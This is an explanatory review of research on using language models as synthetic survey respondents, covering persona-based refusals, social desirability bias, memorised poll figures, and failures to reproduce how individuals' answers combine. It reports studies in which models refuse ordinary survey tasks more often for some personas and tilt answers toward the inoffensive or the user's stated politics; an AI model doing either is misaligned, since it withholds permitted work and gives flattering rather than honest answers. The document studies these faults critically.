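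Synthetic respondents look especially attractive for sensitive questions because nobody has to be embarrassed or upset. *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates* lists sensitive settings among those where they offer practical and ethical benefits. But a model can refuse to answer, which leaves missing data. It can give the answer least likely to offend, whatever the persona. It can also give the answer it associates with the persona's group, which may assign a view to people who don't hold it.

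### When the model declines to answer

Qi and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. On average, 57% of its responses to their American and Chinese opinion questions were unusable, and in the worst case 99.6% were. They suspect that many answers ran past the length limit and that censorship blocked others, particularly on questions about China. They left the model out of the rest of their analysis.

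Models can refuse to answer more often for some personas than for others. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) had 16 open-weight models label texts while answering as people of a given race, religion, gender or disability status. The models refused 1.4% of the time on a logic task but 14.7% of the time when judging how offensive a text was. Across tasks, they refused about 15% of prompts with a Black persona, 12% with a white one, 8% with a Muslim one and 4% with an able-bodied one. These tasks are not survey questions. In most model families, newer models refuse less often. Llama 2 13B refused 87% of the offensiveness prompts, while the newer Llama 3.2 3B refused 0.1%. However, Google's second-generation Gemma models refused more often than the first generation.

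Sharma, Mampally and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Coherence*, found a similar pattern with an actual questionnaire. They asked models to answer a 20-item scale of the stigma women feel after an abortion, using 627 personas built to resemble the 627 American women in the scale's original study. Llama 3.1 8B refused at least once for 107 of the personas. It refused more often for those who were under 19, very religious or without a high-school education. The other models in the main analysis answered for every persona.

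Researchers who delete a model's refusals change who is in the sample. Weighting can restore a group's share, but it assumes that the personas the model answered for resemble those it refused to answer for. Weighting can't restore a group if the model refused to answer for every persona in it. Real people also skip questions, but for their own reasons, while a model's refusals depend on how its developer trained it.

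### The pull towards harmless answers

The best-known early evidence comes from Sun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Random Silicon Sampling*. They prompted GPT-3.5 with 5,441 personas, as many as the 2020 ANES had respondents, and drew each persona's attributes at random from the survey's totals. Joe Biden's share of the simulated two-party vote averaged 57.4% over ten runs, close to the 58.9% in the survey.

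They then asked ten questions about issues. The synthetic and human answers were statistically indistinguishable only on income inequality, although they were also fairly close on gun regulation. Ninety percent of the synthetic respondents said growing racial and ethnic diversity makes the United States a better rather than worse place to live. When asked whether a family is better off if the man works and the woman stays at home, 96% said it makes no difference.

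The pull was stronger for Black personas than for white ones:

| Answer | White, human | White, synthetic | Black, human | Black, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity makes the country better | 54% | 87% | 55% | 98% |
| Favor same-sex marriage | 70% | 77% | 57% | 96% |

In the real survey, white respondents were 13 points more likely than Black respondents to favor same-sex marriage, but in the simulation they were 18 points less likely. Someone using the simulated answers to plan a campaign on the issue would misjudge which group was more likely to oppose it.

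Sun and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 had learned to avoid offense and generalized this too broadly. That fits the answers on race and gender, but it can't be the whole explanation, because in most groups the model did about as badly on the state of the economy, a much less sensitive subject.

### Can a different prompt reduce the bias?

Social desirability bias is the tendency to give survey answers that others will approve of. In *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (December 2025), Chapala, Mironov and Deng tried to reduce this bias by changing the prompt. They repeated the experiment on the same ten questions with Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4.1 mini.

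For nine of the questions, the researchers labeled one answer as socially desirable and measured how much further the synthetic answers leaned towards it than the human answers did. On a question with unordered options, this desirability gap is the difference in the share choosing the desirable answer. On a question with a scale, it is the difference between the average positions, as a percentage of the scale's length. With the original wording, the average gap towards the desirable answer was 22 points for the smaller Llama model, 12 for the larger one and 19 for GPT-4.1 mini.

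The researchers tried four changes to the prompt. First, they rewrote the question in the third person, asking what "this respondent" would think instead of what "you" think, and made the wording of some questions more neutral. Second, they reversed the question, for example by asking whether climate change is unrelated to severe weather. Third, they told the model to value logic and evidence. Fourth, they added a preamble like those used with human respondents, asking for sincerity and promising that nobody would judge the answers. They later tested the third-person wording without any other edits.

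The table shows how each change affected the average size of the gap, in points, ignoring its direction. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording (size of gap) | 31.4 | 17.8 | 19.8 |
| Third person only | −6.4 | +2.9 | −4.3 |
| Third person and neutral wording | −6.5 | +4.3 | −5.0 |
| Reversed question (six questions only) | +1.2 | +15.7 | +11.4 |
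| Instruction to be logical | −5.1 | −1.8 | +4.2 |
| Promise of no judgment | −4.3 | +2.0 | +6.5 |

Third-person wording worked best, but it removed only about a fifth of the gap in the two models it helped. It was also the only change that reduced the gap in both consistently enough to suggest that it would also work on other questions. The instruction to be logical and the promise of no judgment made GPT-4.1 mini reliably worse.

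Some individual results differed from the averages. On gay marriage, the larger Llama model chose the desirable answer less often than real people did, and the full rewording widened the gap. On income inequality, the rewording reduced GPT-4.1 mini's desirability gap but made its answers overall less like people's. Chapala and colleagues therefore count a change as a reduction in bias only if both measures improve and the model originally leaned towards the desirable answer. In a test on the Netherlands, Germany and Great Britain, only two of the eight questions with a desirable answer met this standard in all three countries.

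The labels for which answers are socially desirable are also open to challenge. For instance, probably few Americans are ashamed of wanting less government spending on health insurance. On all nine questions, the answer labeled desirable was the more left-leaning one, so a left-leaning model would get the same score as one that avoids giving offense. The questions on drug addiction and gender roles offer a cleaner test because they divide left and right only weakly, but GPT-4.1 mini's gap was 30 points on drug addiction and slightly negative on gender roles.

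### Does the model answer as if someone were judging it?

Salecha and colleagues (2024) found that models give more desirable answers to personality questionnaires when the context suggests that they are being assessed. This finding partly inspired the third-person wording. It might also explain why the preamble backfired, since a promise not to judge someone's answers brings up judgment. Chapala and colleagues raise this possibility but did not test it.

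They offer two other explanations for why the third person helps. A model predicting a stranger's answer is less prone to agree with the user, and it may stop playing a character and start estimating what people like that tend to say. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) provides separate evidence that models adapt to the user. It tested ten models on contested political topics. Describing the user as liberal moved the answers to the left in every model with enough data, and describing the user as conservative moved them to the right. Swapping a loaded term for another, such as "undocumented migrants" for "illegal immigrants", reversed the side that open-weight models took in 16.9% of matched questions and the side that commercial models took in 4.2%. Human answers also shift with wording, so a silicon sample should use the exact wording of its benchmark.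 The third-person prompt changes that wording, and nobody has put the reworded questions to real people.

### Simulating prejudice

People rarely admit to prejudice when asked directly, so sociologists often use a factorial survey, in which each participant rates several invented people whose attributes vary at random. If foreign applicants get lower ratings than otherwise identical applicants, the difference reveals a bias. Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026), in *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, ran four such experiments with about 500 people each and gave the same descriptions to eleven open-weight models. The models had no personas, so the results show their default tendencies, not how well they can imitate a particular group.

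In one experiment, participants in Germany imagined being landlords and rated on a five-point scale how likely they were to invite an applicant to a viewing. The table compares the human results with those of Llama 3.1 70B before and after instruction tuning.

| Change in the applicant | Humans | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trans woman instead of a cisgender man | −0.21 | −0.18 | +0.05 |
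| Trans man instead of a cisgender man | −0.20 | −0.21 | +0.05 |
| Waiter instead of a civil engineer | −0.27 | −0.12 | −0.05 |

Before tuning, the model reproduced the human bias against trans applicants almost exactly. After tuning, it slightly favored them but still rated waiters lower. This is the clearest of the five pairs, and not all the others follow the same pattern. The untuned Mistral model, for example, already favored trans applicants. In another experiment, some models rated people from Syria as more welcome than people from Poland or Ukraine, while the human participants were biased against people from mainly Muslim countries.

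All eleven models still leaned overall towards the stereotyped guess when Weeber and colleagues gave them questions whose text did not contain the answer. The researchers suggest that a word such as "trans" triggers the polite behavior learned in training, though they did not test this directly. This politeness is welcome in an assistant that screens tenants, but in a simulated survey of landlords it hides the discrimination that the survey is meant to measure.

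The abortion questionnaire shows how a group label can lead a model to the wrong answer. In the original study, Black women worried less than white women about being judged, but four of the five models that Sharma and colleagues analyzed had Black personas worry more. The models also had personas judge themselves less than the real women did. None ever had a persona say that she had never withheld information about her abortion from someone close, although 36% of the women had said this. "Harmless" is therefore too simple a description of the models' answers, which understated self-judgment but overstated secrecy. The women were patients at American clinics, so they may not represent everyone who has had an abortion.

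### A view held by 4 percent

Stigmatized views are often rare, and a topline barely registers a rare view. Suppose, with invented figures, that 4% of the public holds such a view. It is concentrated in a group that makes up 13% of the population, where 20% hold it, against 1.6% of everyone else:

0.13 × 20 + 0.87 × 1.6 = 2.6 + 1.4 = 4.0%.

| What the model does | Group of 13% | Everyone else | Topline | Topline error |
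|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the survey | 20% | 1.6% | 4.0% | 0 |
| Gives the harmless answer to everyone | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4.0 points |
| Refuses for the whole group | No answers | 1.6% | 1.6% | 2.4 points |
| Gives every group the national figure | 4% | 4% | 4.0% | 0 |
| Attributes the view to the wrong people | 0% | 4.6% | 4.0% | 0 |

A model that leaves the view out entirely is wrong about every person who holds it, but its topline is off by only 4 points. That would look like a good result in most of the studies described so far. In Verasight's 2026 experiment, the average topline error was 6.6 points, so this question would have pulled the average down. The last two rows have no topline error, although the figure for the group is 16 or 20 points too low.

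A researcher who looked at this question alone could catch the omission, because the margin of error for a share of 4% in a survey of 1,000 people is only about 1.2 points. But researchers usually average the error over many questions or count anything within a few points as a match, which can hide the omission. Dividing the simulated share by the survey share makes it easier to see. The synthetic sample includes none of the expected 4%, whereas a 4-point shortfall on an evenly divided question would still leave 92% of the expected number.

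### What if the human benchmark is wrong?

People don't always answer sensitive questions truthfully either. If 8% of the public holds a view and half of them deny it, the survey will show 4%. A defender of synthetic respondents could then argue that a mismatch with the survey doesn't prove the model wrong, since the model might be closer to the truth.

This defense works only when the model differs from the survey in the direction of the truth. If the survey finds 4% and the true figure is 8%, a model that estimates 8% would seem to be 4 points off when it is exactly right, but a model that estimates 0% would be 4 points from the survey and 8 from the truth. If people shade their answers towards the acceptable one and the model leans further the same way, correcting the survey makes the model look worse. Most of the errors that Sun and colleagues and Chapala and colleagues attribute to desirability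 are of this kind.

The argument assumes that everyone feels the same pressure. Chapala and colleagues point out that their labels describe pressure in the population as a whole, not in every subgroup. Members of a conservative church, for example, may hide their support for gay marriage. The survey would then understate support in that group, and a model's higher estimate may be closer to the truth. Researchers therefore have to establish which way each group shades its answers before they can say which way the benchmark is wrong.

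### Checking for shaded answers

A list experiment lets people reveal a view without directly admitting to it. Researchers randomly split the sample in half. One half sees three ordinary statements and reports only how many they agree with. The other half does the same with those three statements plus the sensitive one. If the averages are 1.50 and 1.58, the difference of 0.08 implies that 8% agree with the sensitive statement, though nobody can tell which people they are. *Hidden Topics* (2026) explains that this estimate requires people to report their totals truthfully and the added statement not to change their answers to the others. Someone who agrees with all four statements also loses the protection, because a total of four reveals that they agree with the sensitive one.

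The method needs a very large sample. If people's totals have a standard deviation of about 1, the margin of error for a survey of 1,000 is

1.96 × √(1/500 + 1/500) = 0.12,

or 12 percentage points. An estimate of 8% with a margin of 12 points can't settle whether the true figure is 4% or 8%. Getting the margin down to 2 points would take about 38,000 people, and doing so for a group that makes up 13% of the population would take that many from the group alone. A list experiment also gives only a total, so it can't check the answers of individuals.

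A relatively cheap way to check whether people are hiding a sensitive view is to compare interviews with self-completed forms, since people tend to admit more on a form than to an interviewer. If researchers assign people to the two methods at random, and 4% report the view to an interviewer but 7% report it on a private form, at least some of those interviewed held back. The 7% may still be wrong, because people can shade their answers on a form too. Equal figures would not prove that people answered honestly either, since they might hide the view equally in both.

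Both checks are for the human side of the comparison. A list experiment works by removing a person's fear of being exposed to neighbors or an employer, and a synthetic respondent has neither. *Hidden Topics* warns that using the method on models raises separate problems. In the factorial surveys, an indirect technique drew out prejudice in people but not in models.

### Should a model match what people say or what they think?

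Whether a simulation should reproduce dishonest answers depends on what it is for. A campaign that wants to predict next week's poll needs to know what people will say, even if they aren't fully honest. But a health department planning treatment for drug users needs to know how many there actually are, so a model that copied people's denials would mislead it.

Researchers seldom specify whether they want a model to predict what people think or what they would say in a survey, and the prompt may not make it clear. Chapala and colleagues use third-person wording to ask what a respondent would think, but they score the reply against what respondents told the ANES. Their improvements are therefore evidence that the model better predicts what people say. Models are trained on anonymous confessions as well as careful public statements, so there is no reason to assume their answers consistently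 reflect either.

There is no official record of private opinions to check against, so matching what people told a pollster can't show that a model reproduces what they really think.

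## Does a match show that individual people have been simulated?

A researcher can often match a survey's national results without simulating anyone, for example by copying last month's poll or by asking a model what percentage of the public gives each answer. If these methods come as close to the survey as a panel of synthetic respondents does, a close match is no evidence that the panel resembles real people.

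Doudkin (2026) tried the second shortcut in *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*. Doudkin works for Minds AI Labs, which has a commercial interest in synthetic panels, but the results are evidence against the way companies usually validate them. The main analysis used three questions that let people choose several answers. Two came from the Cooperative Election Study and covered Americans' media use and life events. The third came from the Eurobarometer, the European Union's opinion survey, and let Germans pick up to two issues from a list of 16.

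Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 3.7 Flash answered each question as up to 500 personas, each defined only by gender, age group, region and education. Doudkin then asked the same models, without personas, what percentage of the population would choose each option.

| Method | Average error over nine comparisons |
|---|---|
| Personas choose options | 12.39 points |
| Personas state a probability for each option | 5.34 points |
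| No personas, average of up to 20 direct estimates | 6.27 points |
| No personas, one direct estimate | 6.45 points |

The averaged direct estimates were more accurate than the personas that chose options in all nine comparisons. They were more accurate than the personas that stated probabilities in only five of nine, so a panel can be a good way to estimate a total. That second result required a correction on the German question, where two of the models stated probabilities that implied more than six issues per person. Doudkin scaled these down to the permitted two. Without this step, the average error was 11.44 points.

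A survey respondent either visited an emergency room or didn't, so a persona that gives a 22% chance of having visited one isn't answering as a respondent would. Averaging 500 such forecasts is closer to combining 500 partial estimates of the public's answer than to running a survey.

In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) distinguish emulation, in which a model answers as individuals and the researcher adds up the answers, from estimation, in which it predicts the distribution directly. They compared three open-weight models before and after instruction tuning, using 59 Pew questions about the economy. When the tuned version of the largest model estimated the distribution, its total variation distance from the human answers was 0.185. When it answered as individuals, the distance was 0.427, well above the 0.271 for an even split among the options. The same model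 could therefore estimate public opinion fairly well and still produce a very unrealistic set of people. The untuned version was better at emulation (0.274) but worse at estimation (0.223).

### Options that nobody chose

In the panels that chose options, 66 of the 128 options in the main analysis received no votes, counting each option once for every model that answered the question. About 22% of real Americans reported visiting an emergency room, but in two of five models no synthetic respondent did. Similarly, 23% of real Germans named immigration, but in two of three models no synthetic German did. No model's panel contained anyone who had married, had a child or been the victim of a crime.

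Leaving out a rare life event, like leaving out a rare opinion, barely raises the average error. Omitting crime victims, who were 3.9% of the human sample, adds only 0.3 points to the average error across the 13 life events.

Chance could explain why some of the rarest options went unchosen, but not the result for emergency rooms. The 500 personas had only four attributes, so they produced between 57 and 120 distinct prompts, and the models gave nearly the same answer each time a prompt recurred. Even in 120 independent draws, an option that 2.5% of people choose would go unchosen about 5% of the time. Doudkin also suspected the prompt, which told the model to answer according to what was "typical and plausible" for the persona. But in a test with Claude Haiku 4.5, eight of the 13 life events were never chosen, whether the prompt included that phrase, omitted it or asked for one person drawn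 at random.

### Reciting the national figures

All the national results in these tests were public, so they may have been in the models' training data. Doudkin therefore calculated the life-event figures for three groups that had no published tables: Southern men aged 18 to 29 with no more than a high-school education, Southern men aged 30 to 44 with the same level of education, and Southern women over 64 with a four-year degree. Two models simulated each group. The baseline used the national figures for every group.

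Reciting the national figures gave an average error of 7.00 points. Asking directly about the group gave 7.47, and the panels gave 7.65 even when Doudkin counted only the better response format in each comparison. The panels were more accurate than the national figures in three of the six comparisons and less accurate in the other three. Doudkin picked these groups because their answers were unusually far from the national ones, which should have favored any method that makes good use of demographics.

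Three groups and two inexpensive models are a small test, but a follow-up with 30 more groups had a similar result. The national figures were off by 4.85 points as estimates for these groups, while the two models' best panels were off by 5.09 and 6.08. Still, for a typical option, the simulated differences between groups had a correlation of about 0.8 with the real ones, so the panels often matched the real pattern of where an experience was more common but got its overall frequency wrong. That correlation is somewhat inflated because Doudkin chose groups whose answers varied widely.

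### How much does the country's name contribute?

A country label can also make it look as if individuals have been simulated. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026) simulated 685 respondents from each of the 30 countries in the European Social Survey, using 42 questions and two small open-weight models from 2024. For each question, Wang calculated the correlation between the countries' simulated and real averages. The table gives the median of these correlations for Qwen 2.5 7B, the better of the two models.

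| Basis of the estimate | Median correlation across countries |
|---|---|
| Persona with gender, age and birth year | −0.03 |
| The same persona with the country added | 0.52 |
| Country only | 0.52 |
| Full persona with 20 attributes, including country | 0.44 |
| Average of neighboring countries, no language model | 0.55 |

Nearly all of the agreement came from the country's name. Adding education, income, politics and other personal details to the persona did not consistently improve it. The neighbor average, which uses real survey results from the surrounding region, ranked countries about as well as the best persona, and its estimates were much closer to the actual figures. Its typical error was 5.6% of the answer scale's length, compared with 18% for the full persona, and it was more accurate on 41 of the 42 questions.

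Within each country, synthetic respondents' answers barely matched those of the real people they represented. The typical correlation was below 0.03, while a regression on five demographic attributes reached 0.21. Wang repeated a run and found that 95% of the variation among synthetic respondents from the same country was random. A closer match on a country's averages also didn't indicate a closer match on its individuals. Switzerland's averages matched better than Israel's but its individuals matched worse, and more than half of all pairs of countries showed the same kind of reversal.

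The answer scale caused part of the models' failure. Qwen ranked countries backwards on 11 questions, and on ten of them higher numbers meant less of what the question asked about. The prompts for these questions gave only a range of numbers. Most of the reversals disappeared once Wang labeled the two ends of the scale in words, so the 0.44 understates the information the model had about Europe. The labels also raised the correlation for individuals, but only from 0.01 to 0.08.

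The correlation also depends on how the results are summarized. If Wang had put all the questions and countries into one calculation, the correlation would have been 0.82 instead of 0.44. Questions with a scale of 0 to 10 have higher averages than questions with a scale of 1 to 4, for both people and models, and this is enough to make the models' averages look closely related to people's.

### Could the model have memorised the poll?

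A model's training text includes news reports about polls, and often the polls themselves. *Learning from Convenience Samples* (2025) used models to predict how individual Germans voted in 2017 and warns that the election results were probably in the training data. A model could then draw on the national result instead of reasoning from each voter's profile. The untrained models' predictions were so far off that they probably didn't rely heavily on the real result, but this could still happen with any survey that was public before a model's training ended.

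Memorisation is hard to test for. Doudkin named the survey and question and asked three models for the published figures, allowing them to reply that they did not know. They gave that reply in all 180 attempts. When Doudkin removed that option, two of the models gave figures, and their average errors were 0.5 and 1.6 points smaller than when the prompt did not name the survey. This is a slight sign of memorisation, but the models were far from reproducing the published figures. For example, naming the survey moved the average estimate for crime victims from 8.4% to 10.1%, further from the true figure of 3.9%.

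*Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) found stronger signs of memorisation for two heavily cited psychological questionnaires, one on personality and one on values, than for two less cited ones. However, a model that has memorised a questionnaire has not necessarily memorised how a country answered it.

A model can match a survey's topline results without having memorized the exact table. Training on many articles that put support for a policy at around 60% would be enough. This kind of memory is useful to someone who wants the current figure on a familiar question. It becomes a problem when a researcher takes the match as evidence that the model can simulate people, because the researcher will then trust it on a new question for which the training data contains no results.

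### Two questions at 50 percent

Suppose that a model has memorised nothing and gets every topline right. The answers could still combine into people who don't exist. Take two questions to which exactly half the public says yes:

| Who says yes? | Yes to both | Yes to the first only | Yes to the second only | No to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same people | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Unrelated halves | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
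| Opposite halves | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |

All three populations have the same toplines, but the share who say yes to both questions ranges from 0% to 50%. If a% say yes to one question and b% to the other, the share who say yes to both is at most the smaller of a and b, and at least a + b − 100 (or zero, if that is negative). With 80% and 70%, it must be between 50% and 70%, so very popular opinions leave less room for error. Most contested political questions are closer to the 50–50 split in the first example.

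The problem grows with the number of questions. Ten yes-or-no questions allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different sets of answers, but there are only ten toplines from which to determine how common each set is. Correct figures for groups don't determine this either, because any of the three rows could hold within every group.

### How far is each real person from the nearest synthetic one?

Kumagae and Kaneko measure this problem with the respondent coverage gap. They treat one person's answers to 100 questions as a single profile. The distance between two profiles is the average difference per question, where identical answers count as 0 and answers at opposite ends of a scale count as 1. For each real person, they find the nearest synthetic respondent, and then take the distance within which 95% of the real people have such a neighbor. They repeat the calculation among the real people alone and divide:

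coverage gap = 95th-percentile distance from humans to synthetic respondents / 95th-percentile distance from humans to other humans.

If 95% of people have a real neighbor within a distance of 0.20 and a synthetic one within 0.25, the gap is 0.25 / 0.20 = 1.25. A second sample of real people scores about 1, and a higher number means that the synthetic sample leaves some people without anyone like them. Using the 95th percentile keeps the focus on people whom the sample represents badly, without letting one or two unusual people determine the result.

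Six models simulated American respondents to the World Values Survey (WVS) and the ANES. Each comparison was between 100 real and 100 synthetic members of a group that shared up to eight attributes. When answering each question, the model saw up to three of that synthetic respondent's earlier answers. The "corrected" columns give the gap that remained after Kumagae and Kaneko adjusted the models' answers to match the group's human totals on each question.

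| Source of the synthetic respondents | WVS | WVS, corrected | ANES | ANES, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 1.27 | 1.15 | 1.37 | 1.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1.22 | 1.13 | 1.35 | 1.18 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 1.27 | 1.15 | 1.35 | 1.22 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 1.20 | 1.14 | 1.33 | 1.19 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.27 | 1.14 | 1.35 | 1.20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.28 | 1.15 | 1.28 | 1.20 |
| Independent draws from the human totals | 1.16 | – | 1.25 | – |
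| Gaussian copula | 1.04 | – | 1.09 | – |

The independent draws are a very crude simulation. They pick each answer at random in proportion to the group's real totals, so a simulated respondent's view on abortion has no connection with the same respondent's view on religion. All six models did worse than the draws on both surveys. The comparison favors the draws, because they use human results that the models never saw, but it shows how well a simulation can do by matching the totals perfectly without representing individual people.

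Once the models' totals were right too, all six beat the independent draws, so the models do supply some information about which answers go together. They supply less than a Gaussian copula, a statistical technique that reproduces the totals and the strength of the relationship between each pair of questions without using a language model.

Stronger settings narrowed the gap. Showing a model all of the respondent's earlier answers, instead of up to three, improved results in all 12 combinations of model and survey. With all the answers, Gemma 4 12B did significantly better than independent draws on the WVS, as did Llama 3.3 70B on the ANES. The larger GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and GPT-5.4 nano with more reasoning, did very slightly better than independent draws on the ANES. No model did as well as the copula in any setting. Generating many more synthetic people was an inefficient way to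 improve results. With 10,000 per group, the independent draws reached 1.00 on a subset of the WVS, while the three models in that test were still between 1.09 and 1.13.

Kumagae and Kaneko also measured in reverse, from each synthetic respondent to the nearest real person, and found that the models failed in different ways. Llama's respondents were unusually close to real people, so they clustered around common profiles and left out the rest. On the ANES, GPT-5.4 nano, Qwen and gpt-oss-20b produced some respondents whose combinations of answers were unlike anyone's in the human sample.

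Doudkin tested whether the personas captured which options people choose together. Each persona had stated a probability for every option, and Doudkin shuffled these probabilities among the personas, one option at a time. The shuffle leaves every topline unchanged but breaks up each persona's combination of probabilities. If the personas had been realistic individuals, the shuffled data should have been clearly worse at showing which options go together. The shuffled data were better on media use for all three models. They were slightly worse on life events, so the personas contained a little information about combinations, but not reliably.

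### Opinions that fit together too well

People often hold a mix of left-wing and right-wing opinions. Someone may want higher taxes on the rich, tougher sentencing and fewer environmental rules, and see no contradiction. *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) compared answers from 28 models with the 2024 General Social Survey on 52 attitude questions. It measured how much of the variation in answers a single dimension, such as a left-right scale, could explain. One dimension explained substantially more of the variation in the synthetic answers than in the human ones. The synthetic answers also lacked the secondary patterns that cut across the main dimension, and much more of their structure came from the traits in the persona.

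*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) found the same fault in three American surveys and three families of models. The models' answers on unrelated subjects, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as real people's. Party accounted for 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in the models' answers as in real people's. GPT-6.1 Sol, the strongest model in the study, had the most extreme figures, but it answered all the questions in one go, which may have made its answers more consistent.

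Bang and colleagues then adjusted the synthetic answers so that each topline matched the human one. On the survey where they report the result, correlations between unrelated issues were still 1.54 and 2.43 times the human level. Making the answers more random weakened the correlations, but it also made the synthetic people less consistent than real people, who mostly give the same answer when an interviewer asks again ten days later. With more randomness, instructions to be diverse or longer life stories, Qwen's synthetic people were only 33 to 59% as consistent as real ones. A simulated survey of the same people at two dates would show about twice as much change of opinion as really occurred.

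In the European data used in *Answering the persona, not the person*, real people's answers to 15 questions varied along the equivalent of almost ten independent dimensions, while the two models' answers varied along about five. The number of dimensions would be 15 if no answer helped to predict any other, and one if a single trait predicted them all.

Synthetic answers can be too highly correlated even though the usual procedure, which uses a fresh session for each question, combines them at random. They are combined at random only among respondents who share a persona, and the differences between personas are strong enough to dominate the whole sample. If every "strong Republican" gives the party's usual answer on taxes, guns and climate, those answers will be highly correlated across the country, even though the model never connected them within one respondent. The sample then has too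 much correlation from differences between types of people and too little among people of the same type.

### What this does to an analysis

Social scientists usually want to know how survey answers vary with people's characteristics, not just the overall percentages, and regression is their standard tool for finding out. A regression coefficient shows how much an answer changes with one characteristic, such as education, when the others stay the same.

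In 2023, political scientists had ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo rate social and political groups from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), using personas based on 7,530 ANES respondents. The average ratings were similar to the human ones. But when the researchers ran the same regressions on both sets of answers, 48% of the coefficients differed significantly, and 32% of those had the opposite sign. The synthetic data would therefore have reversed the conclusion for about 15% of all the coefficients. The model is long out of date, but the experiment clearly shows that simulated answers can match human averages while getting the relationships between variables wrong.

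*Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) tested 37 language models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, using a survey of 263 Lithuanian employees about their performance, engagement at work and attitudes to change. The models answered the survey's 68 questions as 100 of these employees. An overall score from 0 to 1 combined the distribution of answers with correlations, reliability and relationships between the main concepts. The employees' own answers scored 0.89. The best language model scored 0.81, about the same as the 0.82 scored by a copula, a statistical model, fitted only to the other 163 employees.

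A simple classifier could also tell every model's respondents from the humans almost perfectly, even for the model with the best overall score, but it could not do this for the copula's respondents. So a sample can do well on a broad summary even if its respondents are easy to recognise as artificial.

The synthetic data also made relationships look stronger than they were. Among the real employees, those with a better attitude to change tended to be more engaged, and more engaged employees tended to perform better. This indirect effect was 0.16 on a standardised scale, but between 0.69 and 1.19 in the synthetic data from five of the models. On four of the seven indirect paths that Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė used as a check, the synthetic answers showed a significant effect where the human answers showed none. With only 263 employees, the human survey could have missed a weak effect, but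 the small sample would not explain missing a strong one. A researcher who used the synthetic sample might design a training program around a relationship that hardly exists.

### Does anyone need the individuals?

Most people who commission a poll never look at a single respondent. They want to know whether a policy is popular, and a defender of synthetic samples can say that realistic individuals are beside the point. For some uses that is right:

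| What the user wants to know | Do answers have to combine correctly within a person? |
|---|---|
| What share of the public supports a policy? | No |
| Which of five products do people like most on average? | No |
| Is support higher among women than men? | No, but the figures for both groups must be right |
| How many people want both higher taxes and stricter immigration rules? | Yes |
| What types of voters are there, and how large is each? | Yes |
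| Does trust in government predict vaccination among people of the same age? | Yes |
| How many people changed their minds since last month? | Yes, and each person must also be stable over time |

Election polls often depend on how answers to two questions combine, because pollsters usually report candidate preference among people who are likely to vote. Suppose that half the public prefers candidate A and half intends to vote. If a synthetic sample matches both percentages exactly, A's share among its voters could still be anything from 0% to 100%, because the people who prefer A and the people who intend to vote could be the same people or entirely different ones.

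Researchers also need a realistic estimate of how much individuals differ from one another to decide how many people to recruit for a study. In the ChatGPT experiment, the synthetic answers implied that 33 people would be enough to detect a change in how much partisans prefer their own side. By the usual formula, the human answers implied about 300. The synthetic answers exaggerated the change and varied much too little from one respondent to another, so a study of 33 people would probably have missed the change.

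Simulated answers may be safer to use when a researcher needs only the direction of a difference. In the Lithuanian audit, changing a persona from an ordinary employee to a manager moved the answers in the same direction as the real difference in nearly every case, and by about the right amount on average. A researcher could use such results to decide which of several hypotheses to test on real people.

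The objection also weakens the case for synthetic panels. Besides a percentage, a synthetic panel offers respondents whom the customer can filter, sort into segments and question again, and these uses require the joint structure to be right. A customer who doesn't need them has little reason to create 500 personas, since a single direct question to the model came closer to the published figures in all nine of Doudkin's comparisons with panels that chose their answers. Agents built from long interviews with real people draw on much more information than four demographic attributes, but a matching topline would be no better as evidence that they simulate individual people.

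## Do repairs that improve the national match also help the groups?

Researchers have tried to make simulated answers more accurate by training models on past polls, correcting models' answers with a few human ones, and giving models long interviews with the people they imitate. Each method can reduce the average error. Whether it helps a particular group depends largely on whether it uses human answers from that group, which aren't needed to match national results.

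### Training on the answers of groups

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on examples of the task it will perform. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four open-weight models on 3,229 questions from Pew surveys. Each example paired a question with one of 22 groups, such as people living in the South. Training moved the model's token probabilities towards that group's real answers. Every group had the same number of examples, regardless of its size.

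They tested the models on other Pew questions and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different organization runs. The table gives the Wasserstein distance from the human answers (lower is closer), averaged over the 22 groups.

| Source of the answers | Pew questions | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Equal share for every option | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Llama 3 70B before training | 0.138 | 0.160 |
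| Llama 3 70B after training | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Human respondents, resampled | 0.031 | 0.033 |

The last row is the distance that sampling noise alone would produce. Training closed about 41% of the gap between the model's distance and this limit on the Pew questions, and 50% on the other survey.

The gains were fairly even across groups. For Llama 2 7B, the training closed between 38% and 54% of the gap in each of the 22 groups. It also closed an average of 43% of the gap in 23 groups that were not in the training data. The smallest gains among these were for people whose race the survey recorded as "other" (28%) and for Orthodox Christians (30%).

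A model could improve for every group just by learning how Americans in general answer polls. To check whether this had happened, Suh and colleagues compared each group's real answers with the model's answers for other groups. Real people's answers differ more the further apart their education levels are. The original Llama 2 did not reproduce this pattern, but the fine-tuned version did, even though its training data included only two of the six education levels.

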